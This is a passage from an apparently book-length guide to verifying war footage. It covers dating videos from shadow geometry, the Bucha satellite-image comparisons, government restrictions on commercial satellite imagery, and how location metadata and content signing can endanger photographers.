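$$\sin\delta = \sin\varphi\,\sin h + \cos\varphi\,\cos h\,\cos A$$

Zelevet lies at about 11° north. Take an invented measurement there: a soldier 1.75 metres tall casts a shadow 1.01 metres long, and the path runs due north, with the shadow lying 80° to the left of it. The height divided by the length is 1.73, so the sun's elevation is 60°. The shadow points to 280°, so the sun is at 100°, slightly south of east. Then

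$$\sin\delta = (0.191 \times 0.866) + (0.982 \times 0.5 \times -0.174) = 0.080$$

and the declination is about 4.6° north. The British Sundial Society's *Solar Data 2015 data* lists the declination for every day of that year. It was 4°31′ on 1 April and 4°34′ on 11 September, so both dates fit. The sun passes through every declination twice a year, once on its way north and once on its way south, and the shadow is the same both times.

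The same angles give the time of day. If $H$ is the angle through which the sky still has to turn before noon, then

$$\sin H = \frac{\sin A\,\cos h}{\cos\delta}$$

Here $H$ is 29.6°. The sky turns 15° an hour, so the picture was taken about two hours before solar noon, at about 10:00 solar time.

Investigators usually do this with SunCalc, a website that shows the sun's position and the length of shadows for a chosen place, date and time. They try dates until the website's results match the picture. Bellingcat's *Suncalc*, a guide to the tool, explains that it can't work out a place from a shadow, so the user has to supply a location and test it.

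### What small errors do

SunCalc is very accurate, but measurements from pictures often are not. In the example, if the sun's true azimuth was 102° instead of 100°, the declination falls to 3.6° and the date moves to 30 March. At 98°, the declination rises to 5.6° and the date moves to 4 April. An error of 2° moves the date by two to three days. The soldier's height matters less. If he was really 1.65 metres tall, the date moves by about a day.

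Errors in direction have a larger effect when the sun is low. At an elevation of 20°, the same 2° error would change the declination by almost 2° and the date by nearly five days. This is a problem because a low sun casts long shadows, which are the easiest to see and measure.

The season makes a much bigger difference. Around an equinox the declination changes by about 0.4° a day. Around a solstice it hardly changes, moving by only one degree between 4 and 21 June 2015. An analyst whose figure was one degree too low would date a picture taken on 21 June to 4 June or 8 July. The killings happened close to an equinox, which helped the BBC team date them.

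*Shadow analysis #1* (2025), a worked example from the Belgian cybersecurity laboratory Cylab, shows that even careful measurements can be slightly off. A researcher photographed a 107-centimetre-tall dustbin in a Brussels park. Its shadow was 140 centimetres long, which gives a solar elevation of 37.4°, and the sun's azimuth was 187.19°. By trying dates in SunCalc, the researcher arrived at 18 March 2025 at 13:13. But the formula above turns these angles into a declination of about −1.5°, which the sun reached on 16 March. On 18 March the shadow should have been about 136 centimetres long, so an error of four centimetres accounts for the two-day difference. The angles fit 26 September 2024 equally well, which the post doesn't mention.

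The BBC's date range was wider, from 20 March to 5 April 2015. The sun's declination went from −0°11′ to +6°03′ in that time, which leaves room for an error of about three degrees either way. But a range of 17 days is too wide to show, for example, which patrol was at the nearby base on a given afternoon.

### What shadows cannot settle

Shadows can't identify the year, because the sun's declination on a given date differs by only a fraction of a degree from one year to the next. They would also look much the same from about 7 to 23 September as in the BBC's date range. Press accounts of the investigation don't explain how the team ruled out September, but the rains in Cameroon's Far North last until about then, and a dry, dusty track fits the end of the dry season in March far better. The choice could be much harder in a city, or in a desert where the seasons look alike.

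A trustworthy clock could in principle help to choose between the two dates. In the example, the picture would have been taken at about 10:10 Cameroonian time on 1 April or about 10:03 on 11 September, because sundials run slightly slow in early April and slightly fast in mid-September. But an error of 2° in the elevation moves the calculated time by nearly eight minutes, enough to hide the difference. A camera's clock can still expose a crude fraud, such as a recorded time of 16:00 on a picture with morning shadows, if the investigator knows which way the camera was pointing.

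The mountains in the video disproved the government's claim about Mali. Shadows would not have helped here either, because southern Mali lies at the same latitude as Zelevet. The sun follows the same path there, only later, so a soldier would cast the same shadows on the same day.

Cloud removes shadows, and uneven ground distorts them. If the ground slopes down at 5° away from the sun, shadows lengthen, and a sun 20° above the horizon appears to be only about 15° above it. The slope doesn't change the shadow's compass direction if the object is upright, but a walking man leans, which can change it. Perspective also causes errors. According to Bellingcat's guide, the object and its shadow need to be at right angles to the camera for accurate results, since a shadow pointing towards the lens looks shorter than it is. In the Cameroon video the men walk through the frame, so an analyst can measure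 several shadows and average them, but averaging won't correct an error that they all share, such as one caused by a slope.

Some footage has no obvious landmarks or usable shadows. In March 2022 Russia's defence ministry published a drone video of a strike that it said had hit a Ukrainian battalion's command post in the Donetsk region. Jarvis and Taylor explain in *Struck by a Drone, Verified by Humans* that they could not use shadows, weather or seasonal signs because the footage was grainy and monochrome. They listed what they could see, mainly a narrow river that ran right up to a straight road beside some distinctive houses. They then extracted every river in the Donetsk and Luhansk regions from OpenStreetMap, a public map database, divided the area into a grid and searched along the rivers with the help of volunteers. This led them to the town of Starohnativka. To date the video, they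 searched online for copies from before the ministry's post. They found none, which suggests that the video was new but can't prove it, because older footage might never have been published.

### How investigators guard against mistakes

The safest use of shadows is to rule out places and times. When Amnesty investigated a video of a massacre in the Tigray region of Ethiopia, its team used the terrain to narrow the location to a plateau near the town of Mahibere Dego. The prisoners' and soldiers' shadows were longer than the people were tall, so the sun was below 45° and the time was early morning or late afternoon. Citizen Evidence Lab's *How to Crack Complex Geolocation Challenges* (2021) recounts how the team used the shadows to exclude many parts of the plateau. This needs no exact measurement, because an error of a few degrees would rarely matter.

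Bellingcat's ShadowFinder program reverses the method used in the Cameroon case. The user enters a date, a time and a shadow, and the program marks on a world map every place where that shadow was possible. Bellingcat's guide, *Shadow Finder*, explains that an investigator can reject a supposed location if it lies off the marked line for every feasible date and time. If the declination formula gives a value beyond 23.4°, no date fits, so a measurement or the supposed place must be wrong.

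Independent evidence is a better safeguard against error than more precise measurement. After a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, a photograph appeared of a Buk missile launcher in the town of Torez. In *Building expertise through UGC verification*, Eliot Higgins, the founder of Bellingcat, explains how he used the direction of the shadows to estimate that the photograph was taken at about 12:30. Interviews with residents and social media posts about the launcher's movements later supported that time. Higgins also recommends checking other people's geolocations.

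Jarvis and Taylor posted their clues and doubts on Twitter, and experienced drone operators confirmed their guess that an arrow on the drone's display pointed north. If the guess had been wrong, they would have searched for a road running in the wrong direction. Public checking works best for a widely shared video, because an investigator who holds the only copy of a witness's footage can't post it without exposing the witness. People in a crowd don't check independently if they all start from the same suggestion. A location that an AI model proposes for a photograph is another suggestion that somebody has to test.

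The team's openness also let outsiders find weak points. Strick compares this way of publishing to handing over a cake with its recipe and ingredients. The BBC showed its matched features in a film and a Twitter thread, so a reader who doubts the path or the trees can check them in Google Earth. The dates are harder to check because the accounts of the investigation give the resulting range of dates but not the angles used to work it out.

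### Image generators, light and real places

These methods assume that the camera recorded a real scene. Image generators used to make detectable errors in the geometry of a scene. *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2023) describes programs trained to recognise generated pictures from their shadows, straight lines and perspective alone, without using the pixels' brightness or colour. The paper's full title includes the claim that generative models "don't know Projective Geometry", qualified by "for now".

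Image models have improved since, though unevenly. *ControlVP* (2025) presents a tool that lets users correct generated pictures in which parallel lines, such as kerbs and rooflines, don't meet at a common point in the distance. In *PICABench* (2025), a test of how well image-editing models respect physics, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 63% and 71% in the two lighting categories, and Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 59% and 65%. Newer models have probably done better, so a plausible shadow is weak evidence that a picture is authentic, though an impossible one is still good evidence of manipulation.

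*Where Did the Light Come From?* (Morita, Kitada and colleagues, 2026) suggests that image generators handle light better than the AI models people might use to check their output. The study used two versions of each of 458 real scenes, one with an object's true shadow and one with the object and its shadow mirrored so that the shadow disagreed with the light. In picking the correct version, 19 open models that interpret images did little or no better than guessing. GPT-5 got 54% and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 63%, while people got 91%. The models did much better when an image generator first drew the missing shadow. Editors should therefore give little weight to a chatbot's judgment of whether the shadows in a war photograph look right, at least until somebody has tested newer models.

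Shadows that agree with one another may still be wrong for the claimed place and date. At Zelevet in December, the noon sun stands in the south at about 56°, and a man 1.75 metres tall casts a shadow about 1.2 metres long, pointing north. A generated picture could have consistent shadows twice that length, and nobody would notice the error without doing the calculation. A forger would have to get the sun right for the exact place and date, as well as the ridge line, the kink in the path, the trees and the state of each building.

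No published test seems to show whether current AI generators can reproduce a particular small village closely enough to pass that comparison. But a forger could start from a real photograph of the village and add false people, and the landscape would pass every check because it is genuine. A minister who wanted to dismiss the Cameroon video today would probably blame AI, and matching the ridge line would not be enough to disprove that. The soldiers' own pictures on Facebook, the nicknames on the soundtrack and testimony from the area would be harder to explain away.

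## Bucha, 2022: checking street footage against satellite images

Satellite images dated the Cameroon killings only to within a period of more than a year, which was enough because the main dispute was over which country they happened in. In Bucha, a town just north-west of Kyiv, nobody disputed the location, and the argument was over a difference of a few days. Russian troops took full control of the town by 5 March 2022 and stayed until 30 March, according to OHCHR's *Killings of Civilians* (2022), a report by the UN human rights office. On the evening of 1 April, videos of bodies in civilian clothes along Yablunska Street appeared on Telegram and Twitter. If the bodies were there before 30 March, they were lying on a street that Russia controlled.

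On 3 April Russia's foreign ministry called the footage "another hoax" and said no such evidence had emerged until the fourth day after its troops left. Bellingcat's *Russia's Bucha 'Facts' Versus the Evidence* (2022) compares this claim with earlier posts. One video was on Telegram by 20:18 Ukrainian time on 1 April. That morning the Russian channel TV Zvezda had reported that marines were still searching settlements in the area, and the secretary of Bucha's council had warned residents of mines and corpses. The posts cut the time available for staging the scene from four days to about two at most, which might still be enough.

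Pro-Russian accounts also claimed that one corpse raised its arm and another sat up. DW's *Fact check* (2022) found that the "arm" was a raindrop on the windscreen of the car from which the video was filmed, and that the curved wing mirror distorted the second body. Dirk Labudde, a professor of digital forensics, went through the video frame by frame for DW and agreed. This refuted the supposed evidence of acting but didn't date the bodies.

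### Matching the street to the satellite images

In the New York Times on 4 April, Malachy Browne, David Botti and Haley Willis compared the street videos with satellite images from Maxar, an American company. The images show dark objects about the size of human bodies appearing on the street between 9 and 11 March. DW reported that the bodies in an image from 19 March, 11 days before the Russian withdrawal, lay in exactly the same positions as in a video from 2 April.

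The videos showed clothing, wrecked cars and, in other footage from the town, hands tied behind a back, but their only reliable date was that of the upload. The satellite images were dated, but without the videos for comparison, the dark shapes in them could have been rubbish bags. Jeffrey Lewis, a satellite imagery expert at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, told Reuters that the images showed "lumps on the ground" in the same positions beside the same cars and buildings as in the videos. One such match could be a coincidence, but a series of them along one street is very unlikely to be.

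Other newsrooms checked this independently. *Satellite images show civilian deaths in Ukraine town* (Doyle, 2022) reports that Maxar gave Reuters nine images from 18, 19 and 31 March, and that at least four appeared to show bodies. An Agence France-Presse team on the street on 2 April saw at least 22 bodies in civilian clothes. Several were in the same place and position as in the 19 March image, the agency reported in *Satellite images show bodies in Bucha for weeks, rebutting Moscow claim*. Because the agency's own team saw the bodies, this comparison didn't depend on an anonymous uploader. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British group that maps footage from the war, obtained a 21 March image from another American company, Planet, which showed the same pattern.

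UN investigators visited the town and interviewed witnesses. They found that at least 14 civilians had been shot and left where they fell along a 150-metre stretch of Yablunska Street. One case fits the satellite dates closely. At about 10:00 on 10 March, soldiers led three men with bound hands to a junction on the street and shot them. A witness filmed the moments before the shooting, and nobody collected the bodies until April.

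Not every death on the street happened between 9 and 11 March. OHCHR says soldiers shot a 68-year-old man on his bicycle at another junction on 5 March, and it obtained a video from 7 March showing five more dead men on the same stretch. The bodies may have lain outside the part of the street that the Times compared, or the image of 9 March may not have been clear enough to show them. A satellite comparison gives the dates between which a shape became visible, but the person may have died earlier.

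*How Russian Soldiers Ran a “Cleansing” Operation in Bucha* (Kinetz, Stashevskyi and Stepanenko, 2022), an investigation by the Associated Press and the PBS programme Frontline, later used security camera footage from the occupation and phone calls intercepted by Ukraine's government. The footage showed soldiers leading nine men along the street at gunpoint at 11:08 on 4 March. In a call on 14 March, a soldier told his mother that there were dead civilians on the streets and that "our people" had shot them. This investigation took until November, whereas satellite images were used to answer Russia's claim within days.

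### Whose date had to be trusted

Relying on the image of 19 March means trusting Maxar's date for it, which is easier than trusting an uploader's. An uploader may be anonymous, may not have filmed the video and can attach any date to it. Outsiders track the orbits of a satellite company's satellites, so the company couldn't credibly claim an image from a moment when the satellite was elsewhere. Maxar also had no part in filming the street. Kelley draws a related distinction, noting that satellite imagery is often open-source evidence but never user-generated.

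Russian officials and their supporters disputed the date. On 7 April the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Maxar had a close relationship with the Pentagon and that its images had no dates. WarOnFakes, a pro-Russian site that presents itself as a fact-checker, said Maxar's archive contained no image from 19 March. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Disinformation & Denial* explains that the site's search settings had filtered the image out because of the satellite's viewing angle. Apollo Mapping, an independent seller of satellite images, also listed the image, with a capture time of 09:08:31 UTC.

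WarOnFakes also repeated a claim by the Telegram channel Rybar that the shadows didn't match a capture time of 09:00. But the capture time was 09:08 UTC, which was 11:08 in Bucha. The sun was then at 161°, a little east of south, which matched the shadow of a post in the image. At 09:00 local time the sun would have been at about 126°, so confusing UTC with local time explains the whole discrepancy.

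This match does not confirm the date, although CIR says it confirms both the date and the time. At 09:08 UTC on 1 April the sun would have been in almost exactly the same direction, at about 43° above the horizon instead of 37°. Shadow length would have been a better test. A six-metre lamp post would cast a shadow of about 7.8 metres on 19 March and 6.5 metres on 1 April, a difference of roughly four pixels in Maxar's sharpest images. Without that measurement, the evidence for the date is the catalogue and the agreement with Planet's image.

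Peskov's point about the Pentagon has some merit, because the US government is an important Maxar customer. Planet is also American, so its image is good protection against a mistake or forgery by one company, but less so against pressure from Washington on both. The AFP team's photographs and the UN's interviews are better evidence against that possibility. Russia has its own imaging satellites, and a dated picture of an empty street from late March would have been strong counter-evidence. DW noted on 5 April that no Russian institution had offered any evidence.

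### What satellites miss

Bodies are near the limit of what commercial satellites can show. Maxar's WorldView-3 satellite records detail down to 31 centimetres, according to Live Science's *How satellite technology uncovered evidence of a Russian massacre of civilians*. Someone lying on the ground covers roughly 1.7 by 0.5 metres, which gives the following sizes:

| Satellite images | Width of one pixel on the ground | Pixels covered by a body |
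|---|---|---|
| Maxar's WorldView-3 | 31 cm | About 9 |
| Planet's high-resolution satellites | 50 cm | About 3 |
| Planet's daily survey | About 3 m | A tenth of one |
| The EU's free Sentinel-2 images | 10 m | Less than a hundredth of one |

Nine pixels can't show a face, a wound or a uniform, or whether someone is dead. Analysts recognised the bodies because they knew from the street videos where to look. The free images and the daily survey are useful for identifying burnt-out blocks and large graves, but not a killing like those on Yablunska Street.

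The time between usable images also determines what they can prove. CIR's report shows an image from 28 February beside the one from 19 March. Those two are enough to refute the claim that the bodies were placed after 30 March, but not to rule out that the victims died in the street fighting that peaked on 3 and 4 March, before Russia had full control. The images from 9 and 11 March narrow the period in which the bodies appeared to two days well inside the occupation.

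Cloud lengthens the gaps between usable satellite images. Suppose a satellite can photograph a town once a day and cloud hides it on two days out of three. The chance of getting no clear image in three days is $(2/3)^3$, or about 30%, and in a week about 6%. The real chances are higher because cloudy days tend to come together. Kinetz and colleagues describe 4 March, when soldiers killed at least nine men at their headquarters on Yablunska Street, as a cold, grey morning. Radar satellites can take images through cloud, but those from the free European ones are far too coarse to show a body.

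Many killings leave nothing that a satellite can photograph. OHCHR describes two men whom soldiers shot in the yard of an apartment block on 28 March, at about 8:30. The wife of one of them buried both there the same day, so a satellite passing at 11:00 the next morning would not have recorded their bodies. Other victims died in basements and houses. A satellite that passes once a day is also very unlikely to record a shooting that lasts a few minutes, and a satellite that relies on daylight cannot record a shooting at night.

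The images also could not show who fired. The New York Times investigated for eight months and named the 234th Air Assault Regiment, from Pskov in Russia, as the unit responsible. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of The New York Times*, which reproduces the findings, describes how reporters obtained a database of calls from the Bucha region to Russia and searched it for the victims' phone numbers. Soldiers had used the victims' phones to call home, often within hours of the deaths. The reporters traced the calls to relatives' social media profiles, which helped them identify two dozen paratroopers. *New Evidence Identifies Russian Unit Behind Bucha Executions* (Dzhulay, 2025) adds dashcam and drone footage that points to the same regiment.

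### Withheld images

The Bucha comparison was possible because two American companies released images less than three weeks old, and their government had no reason to object. The US government has restricted such images in other cases. KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking website, lists a US law that limited American companies' images of Israel to a resolution of 2 metres, at which a body covers about a fifth of a pixel. The limit was later relaxed to 0.4 metres. During the war in Afghanistan, a US defence agency bought exclusive rights to all the Ikonos satellite's images of the country. In March 2025, the US government temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to Maxar images supplied through a government programme.

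The restrictions in 2026 affected journalists directly. On 28 February, the day the Iran war began, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 175 people, most of them children. GIJN reports that news organisations used satellite images and videos to conclude that an American Tomahawk missile was probably responsible. Planet then delayed its high-resolution images of the region by 96 hours, and soon extended the delay to 14 days for Iran, the Gulf states, nearby allied bases and existing conflict zones (Al-Monitor, 2026).

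On 4 April Planet told customers that it would withhold images of the conflict region indefinitely. Shakil (2026) reports for Reuters that the company was complying with a US government request to all satellite imagery providers. In an email quoted by The Jerusalem Post, Planet described the request as voluntary. Maxar's imagery business, now called Vantor, said it had received no such request, but it also limited access under its own rules.

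Kener's Russian-language article *250,000 images show the scale of destruction in Iran* (2026) reports that Planet restored access in early July to about 250,000 images going back to 9 March. The images show damage to nearly 800 military sites in Iran. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) also reports the restoration. But that month the European Union began delaying its free Sentinel images of parts of the Middle East by 24 hours. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian technology site, traces the decision to an American diplomatic request of 26 May.

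Euronews' *Satellite images of the Middle East war withheld at Washington's request* (2026, in Hungarian) reports that by 30 November Planet was again restricting images at Washington's request, including those of Gaza and southern Lebanon, where they help people assess harm to civilians. American officials and members of Congress fear that Iran uses commercial images to target US military sites, according to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (2026). Abdel-Ghani (2026) relays a New York Times report on the pressure under a headline that gives a different motive, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*.

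The military concern is reasonable for a new picture of an air base but much weaker for a month-old picture of a bombed school, and a hold on pictures of a whole region covers both. The government asking for the hold was also a party to the war and probably the source of the missile that hit Minab.

Under a 14-day delay, the Bucha image of 19 March would have come out on 2 April, still in time for the Times's comparison. Under Planet's 2026 hold, it would not have come out until July, while Russia repeated that the scene was staged. A court could still have used the image then, provided the company had taken and kept it.

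Journalists found partial substitutes. Evan Hill of the Washington Post told CJR that images released by Iran could "kind of make up the gap" left by American companies. But a party to the war supplies the dates of these images, so an investigator has to check them almost as carefully as an uploader's video. The main advantage of the Bucha images was that neither army had supplied them.

### False satellite images

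Satellite images can be false too, often in the same ways as photographs taken on the ground. In July 2014 Russia's defence ministry presented satellite pictures as evidence that Ukraine had moved Buk missile launchers around the time a missile shot down flight MH17. Bellingcat compared the pictures with commercial images of the same places. Vegetation and other details didn't fit the dates the ministry gave, and Bellingcat concluded that the dates were false.

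AI can also fake satellite images. In *Deep fake geography?* (2021), Bo Zhao of the University of Washington and colleagues trained a program on satellite images of Seattle and Beijing, then used it to redraw a neighbourhood of Tacoma, near Seattle, in the style of each city. The roads stayed where they were, but the buildings and greenery changed. The team also found measurable differences between its fakes and real images, for instance in colour and fine texture. Newer generators may not leave the same traces. A forger who adds craters to a real image of a base has to fake very little, and matching the roads and buildings to a map won't expose the change.

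Wolman (2026), writing on the Israeli news site ynet, reports that by June 2026 AI-manipulated satellite images had become part of the war between Israel, the United States and Iran. He also describes decoy targets. A satellite image of a decoy is genuine but the object on the ground is fake, as in a photograph of a staged street scene.

The best check on a suspicious satellite image is another image of the same place from the same day, preferably from a different company. Older images can also help, because a fake made from one may still show the same parked cars or shadows. When companies withhold new images, journalists can still use archive images from before the war, but they may not have access to the one that would settle the question. Someone who publishes a fake image of a destroyed base can then expect it to circulate for weeks or months before anyone outside governments can compare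 it with a real one.

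## Location data as a danger to photographers

If a resident films from a window in an occupied town, the coordinates that help an investigator place her video can also help soldiers find that window. Satellite images don't carry the same risk, and Maxar and Planet put nobody in Bucha in danger by publishing the exact position of theirs. C2PA (2024) lists the risk to people who film in a harm assessment of its own standard. It gives the example of a human rights activist who includes a location by accident and is then targeted, and it rates both the severity and the likelihood as high. Those ratings are the assessors' judgements, not counts of cases, and few published cases give enough detail to check.

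### Two famous exposures

In December 2012 John McAfee, founder of the antivirus company McAfee, was on the run from Belize, where police wanted to question him about a neighbour's killing. Journalists from Vice magazine had joined him. VICE's *On the lam with John McAfee* withheld their whereabouts "for their own safety", but the magazine's iPhone photograph revealed their location. It contained the coordinates of a hotel swimming pool in Izabal, Guatemala, according to CJR. The security analyst John Bambenek also read coordinates from the original file before Vice replaced it.

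The photographer then wrote on Facebook that someone had manipulated the coordinates, and McAfee claimed to have falsified them himself. New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) reported that he apologised to Vice for interfering with its objectivity. He soon admitted on his blog that the location was real, and Guatemalan police arrested him two days after the picture appeared. The coordinates certainly exposed his location, but their part in the arrest is less clear, because McAfee had by then hired a lawyer and planned a press conference in Guatemala City.

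His denial was plausible for a while because anyone can edit EXIF data. A signature covering the coordinates would have made it much harder to believe. Promoters of signing rarely mention this risk. If soldiers question a photographer about a picture, she can say that the recorded location is wrong, but they may not believe her if the signature is valid.

The evidence for the US Army's best-known warning is much weaker. *Geotagging poses security risks* (Rodewig, 2012), an article on the Army's website, describes a 2007 incident recalled by Steve Warren, an intelligence official at Fort Benning. Soldiers photographed newly arrived helicopters at a base in Iraq and put the pictures online. Warren said the enemy used the pictures to work out exactly where the helicopters stood, then destroyed four AH-64 Apaches with mortars.

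Warren names no base or unit. He had just explained that smartphones embed coordinates, but he does not say that these pictures contained any. Few phones or cameras had satellite receivers in 2007 (the first iPhone, released that year, did not), and a picture of a flight line may show where the aircraft are even without embedded coordinates. A week later, *Insurgents Used Cell Phone Geotags to Destroy AH-64s in Iraq* (2012), on Military.com, stated as fact that the pictures were geotagged. The attack may well have happened as Warren described it, but it is poor evidence for the danger of embedded coordinates.

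No published account from Ukraine, Gaza, Sudan or Syria seems to establish that an army found a journalist or resident through coordinates stored in a picture. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because armies seldom explain how they chose a target, and to prove the link an outsider would have to know which file the army had seen. Slides that WITNESS presented in 2022 mention "recurring cases in human rights" alongside McAfee's case, and organisations that know of such cases have good reasons to keep the victims' names private.

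### Landmarks and phone signals

The better-documented wartime cases involve what a picture showed or what a device transmitted. In March 2022 a Russian strike on the Retroville shopping centre in Kyiv killed at least eight people. Ukrainian authorities blamed a man who had posted a TikTok video of military vehicles near the centre. Deleting the video's metadata would not have hidden the location, because people who knew the area could recognise it. Russia may have found the target without the video, since its defence ministry released drone footage of a rocket launcher near the centre.

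*Mapping your life* (Campbell, 2011) gives a similar example from the US Army, in which an artillery officer in Iraq posted pictures of his unit preparing to transport a large amount of cash. The pictures revealed the mission regardless of what their metadata contained.

In February 2012 Syrian artillery killed the American reporter Marie Colvin and the French photographer Rémi Ochlik at a house in Homs that local activists used as a media centre. A US federal court held the Syrian government responsible in 2019. The court had evidence that Syrian forces had intercepted signals from the journalists' broadcasts and that an informant had confirmed the location. Syria did not defend the case, so nobody tested that evidence in cross-examination, though the judge still had to find it satisfactory.

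Phones can also reveal a location without any broadcast or photograph. According to the digital rights group EFF, people have used location data from the advertising industry to track union organisers and US military personnel. The data comes from ordinary apps that have permission to read the phone's position. A photographer who removes the location data from every picture can still reveal where she is by carrying her usual phone.

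### Who is in danger, and from whom

A foreign photographer can often leave after a few days, but her driver, her interpreter and the family that put her up usually can't, and location data in pictures taken in the family's home gives their address. In 2006 the reporter Quinn Norton photographed a then-anonymous founder of the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay in his living room in Sweden. She wanted to crop out his face, but a camera file can include a small preview of the uncropped picture, as well as any coordinates, so she took a screenshot of the cropped version and sent her editor only that. CJR presents the story as advice to journalists. A precise time and place can also help a commander identify the prisoners or patients in a picture.

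Location data may also expose photographers to prosecution. Since March 2022, Ukrainian law has in certain circumstances allowed prison terms of up to 12 years for publishing the position or movements of Ukrainian forces without authorisation. In occupied Crimea in 2021, Russia's security service detained Vladyslav Yesypenko, a freelancer for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, and accused him of filming for Ukrainian intelligence. A court later convicted him of an explosives offence, which he denied. In a spying case, a signed record of where and when someone filmed a bridge could be the prosecution's strongest evidence.

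C2PA anticipates several ways a state could misuse its standard. For instance, journalists would like to search signed pictures by location, and police could use the same search to find out who was filming in a district. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (2025), by Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon, discusses another of C2PA's scenarios, in which a government issues signing certificates to its citizens and uses them to persecute journalists. Kaye and Dixon also quote an election specialist who tested the system on an observation mission and warned of "persecution through metadata", since a record may identify a particular phone and its owner.

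### Stripping, rounding and waiting

The usual protection is to strip the metadata from a copy before publishing it. This does little harm to the evidence if the photographer keeps the original, but if she has only the stripped copy, she has lost the camera's time, its coordinates and usually its signature. Norton's screenshot method is safer for the source but produces weaker evidence, because it replaces the original file with a picture of it. CJR warns that ordinary photo programs may not clear every metadata field, and that a social network may remove the location from a picture while recording where the user was when she posted it. It advises switching off location access for social media apps.

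Rounding the coordinates can help hide a photographer's exact position while keeping part of the evidence. Near Kharkiv, coordinates rounded to two decimal places put a picture in a box about 1.1 kilometres from north to south and 0.7 kilometres from east to west. That would disprove a claim that the picture came from another town, but it could not establish which building a shell had hit. Rounding also would not protect someone in a village that fits inside the box. The device would have to round the coordinates before signing them.

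Delaying publication helps when the danger is temporary. A resident of Bucha who filmed soldiers with their captives in March 2022 would have taken a great risk by publishing the video while Russian troops were still in the town. Waiting gives a government time to establish its own version of events, but it need not weaken the proof of when a picture existed. A trusted timestamp requires only a hash of the file, so a photographer can obtain one immediately and publish the picture months later, although connecting to a network to get it may itself be dangerous. Hosts and assistants may remain at risk long after the photographer has left, so the release date should depend on their safety too.

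### Signed redaction

The photographer of the burnt-out bus could use C2PA's redaction method to remove her coordinates openly if they are in the manifest. The coordinates in Pixel 10 photographs are unsigned and not in the manifest, so the method would not cover them. If one statement contains both the coordinates and her camera model, her software can mark that statement as removed and add another giving only the camera model.

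Kaye and Dixon explain that when a statement is redacted from a picture's record, the record can keep the statement's label, so a reader may know what kind of information is missing. This is good for evidence but may put the photographer in danger, because a soldier who finds the redacted picture on her phone then knows that a fuller version exists. Some statements, including the list of edits, can't be redacted at all because C2PA considers them essential to the picture's history.

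Removed data can also be recovered, because some systems store manifests on a server and find them again through a watermark or a fingerprint of the image. C2PA (2024) warns that such a search may reattach an earlier manifest containing information that somebody had redacted. AFP's watermark leads readers to the original photograph, which helps them check a crop but would also expose a witness whom the crop was meant to hide. C2PA recommends letting creators choose whether to use these servers and allowing them to delete their records.

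Most of these safeguards are recommendations. *Content Credentials*, the C2PA specification, says that makers are "strongly encouraged" to let creators control what a record includes. In *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards*, Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory (2025) describe the harm assessment led by WITNESS, which identified 38 potential harms after consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok. They acknowledge that the accompanying guidance is voluntary and that companies could cite it to suggest they had dealt with the problem.

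### Sealed originals

If a picture may become evidence, it is better to publish a copy without the location data and seal the original. Reuters did this in its Ukrainian trial, publishing only two pictures with their records. *How An Eyewitness Mode Helps Activists (and Others) Be Trusted* (Gregory, 2014) proposes a general version for activists. An independent notary would confirm that the picture and its sensor data existed at a certain time, while a separate service kept the data encrypted for the people meant to see it. Starling Lab's *ProofMode Authentication* describes a similar prototype, a modified version of the messaging app Signal that let a photographer register a picture's hash publicly and send the file itself privately.

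The public can't compare the clean copy with the original, so it has to trust whoever holds the original. Betts and Vazquez Llorente point out that activists who keep footage on their own drive or email account will have to convince a court that nobody altered it there. Footage held by an outside organisation is more persuasive, but a court or government may compel the organisation to hand over the coordinates. The safest holder is probably one outside the reach of the army concerned, and it should know no more about the photographer than it needs to.

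### ProofMode

ProofMode, a free app that the developers' group Guardian Project made with WITNESS, leaves photographers most of the choice about when to record and share location data. *Combating “Fake News” With a Smartphone “Proof Mode”* (n8fr8, 2017) describes the design. When someone takes a picture with her normal camera, the app computes a hash, records details such as the GPS position and nearby mobile and Wi-Fi networks, and signs it all with a key it created when it was installed. It stores this proof in a separate file, so she can post the picture alone or use the "Share Proof" command to send both to a lawyer. She can also switch the app off before entering a dangerous place.

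ProofMode keeps its proof separate and was designed to leave the original file unchanged, so any coordinates the phone's camera adds stay in the picture until the photographer removes them. The 2017 design also deliberately left the proof files unencrypted, so a soldier who unlocked the phone could read them. eyeWitness encrypts its files for this reason, but it also decides where they go. ProofMode never requires the photographer's name, but sharing proof for several pictures would show that they came from the same installation, because the key stays the same.

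ProofMode now supports C2PA, whose manifests usually sit inside the image file. If the app puts the location there, users lose the protection of keeping it in a separate file unless they export a clean copy. The developer, Postmodern Apps, also lists identifiers under "Data Used to Track You" in the app's privacy label on Apple's App Store. It may be reading Apple's categories cautiously, but people choosing a safety tool would want an explanation. Guardian Project warns on its undated page *ProofMode* that the app has not had a full technical, security or legal audit and that no court has tested its records.

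Having such an app can itself be dangerous. WITNESS's *Ticks or it didn't happen* (2019) discusses Tella, an app for human rights work that encrypts pictures and hides them from the phone's main gallery. Gregory had argued in 2014 that a special app might single out its user as an activist, and that phone makers should therefore offer a proof mode to everyone. Google's Pixel 10 now signs pictures in its ordinary camera app, and the iPhone 18 Pro's camera app has the optional Reference mode. An observer can't infer much about the owner's politics from a signed picture on either phone.

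### Credentials that hide the signer

A signature can expose a photographer even when the file contains no location, because it may link her pictures to one another or to her device. Paquin (2026) compares four remedies in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, and the table gives his assessment.

| Signing method | Can viewers link two pictures? | Can the certificate's issuer trace them? | Does it fit the current C2PA standard? |
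|---|---|---|---|
| A certificate the photographer makes herself | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes |
| A new certificate for each picture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Signatures designed to be unlinkable | No | No | No |
| A mathematical proof that replaces the certificate | No | No | Partly |

Google gives every Pixel 10 picture a new certificate but can still recognise each certificate it issued. With a zero-knowledge proof, the camera signs the picture normally, and the photographer then replaces the signature with a proof that a trusted authority had certified the signing key, without revealing which key it was. Paquin has built a prototype, but existing validators can't read its proofs.

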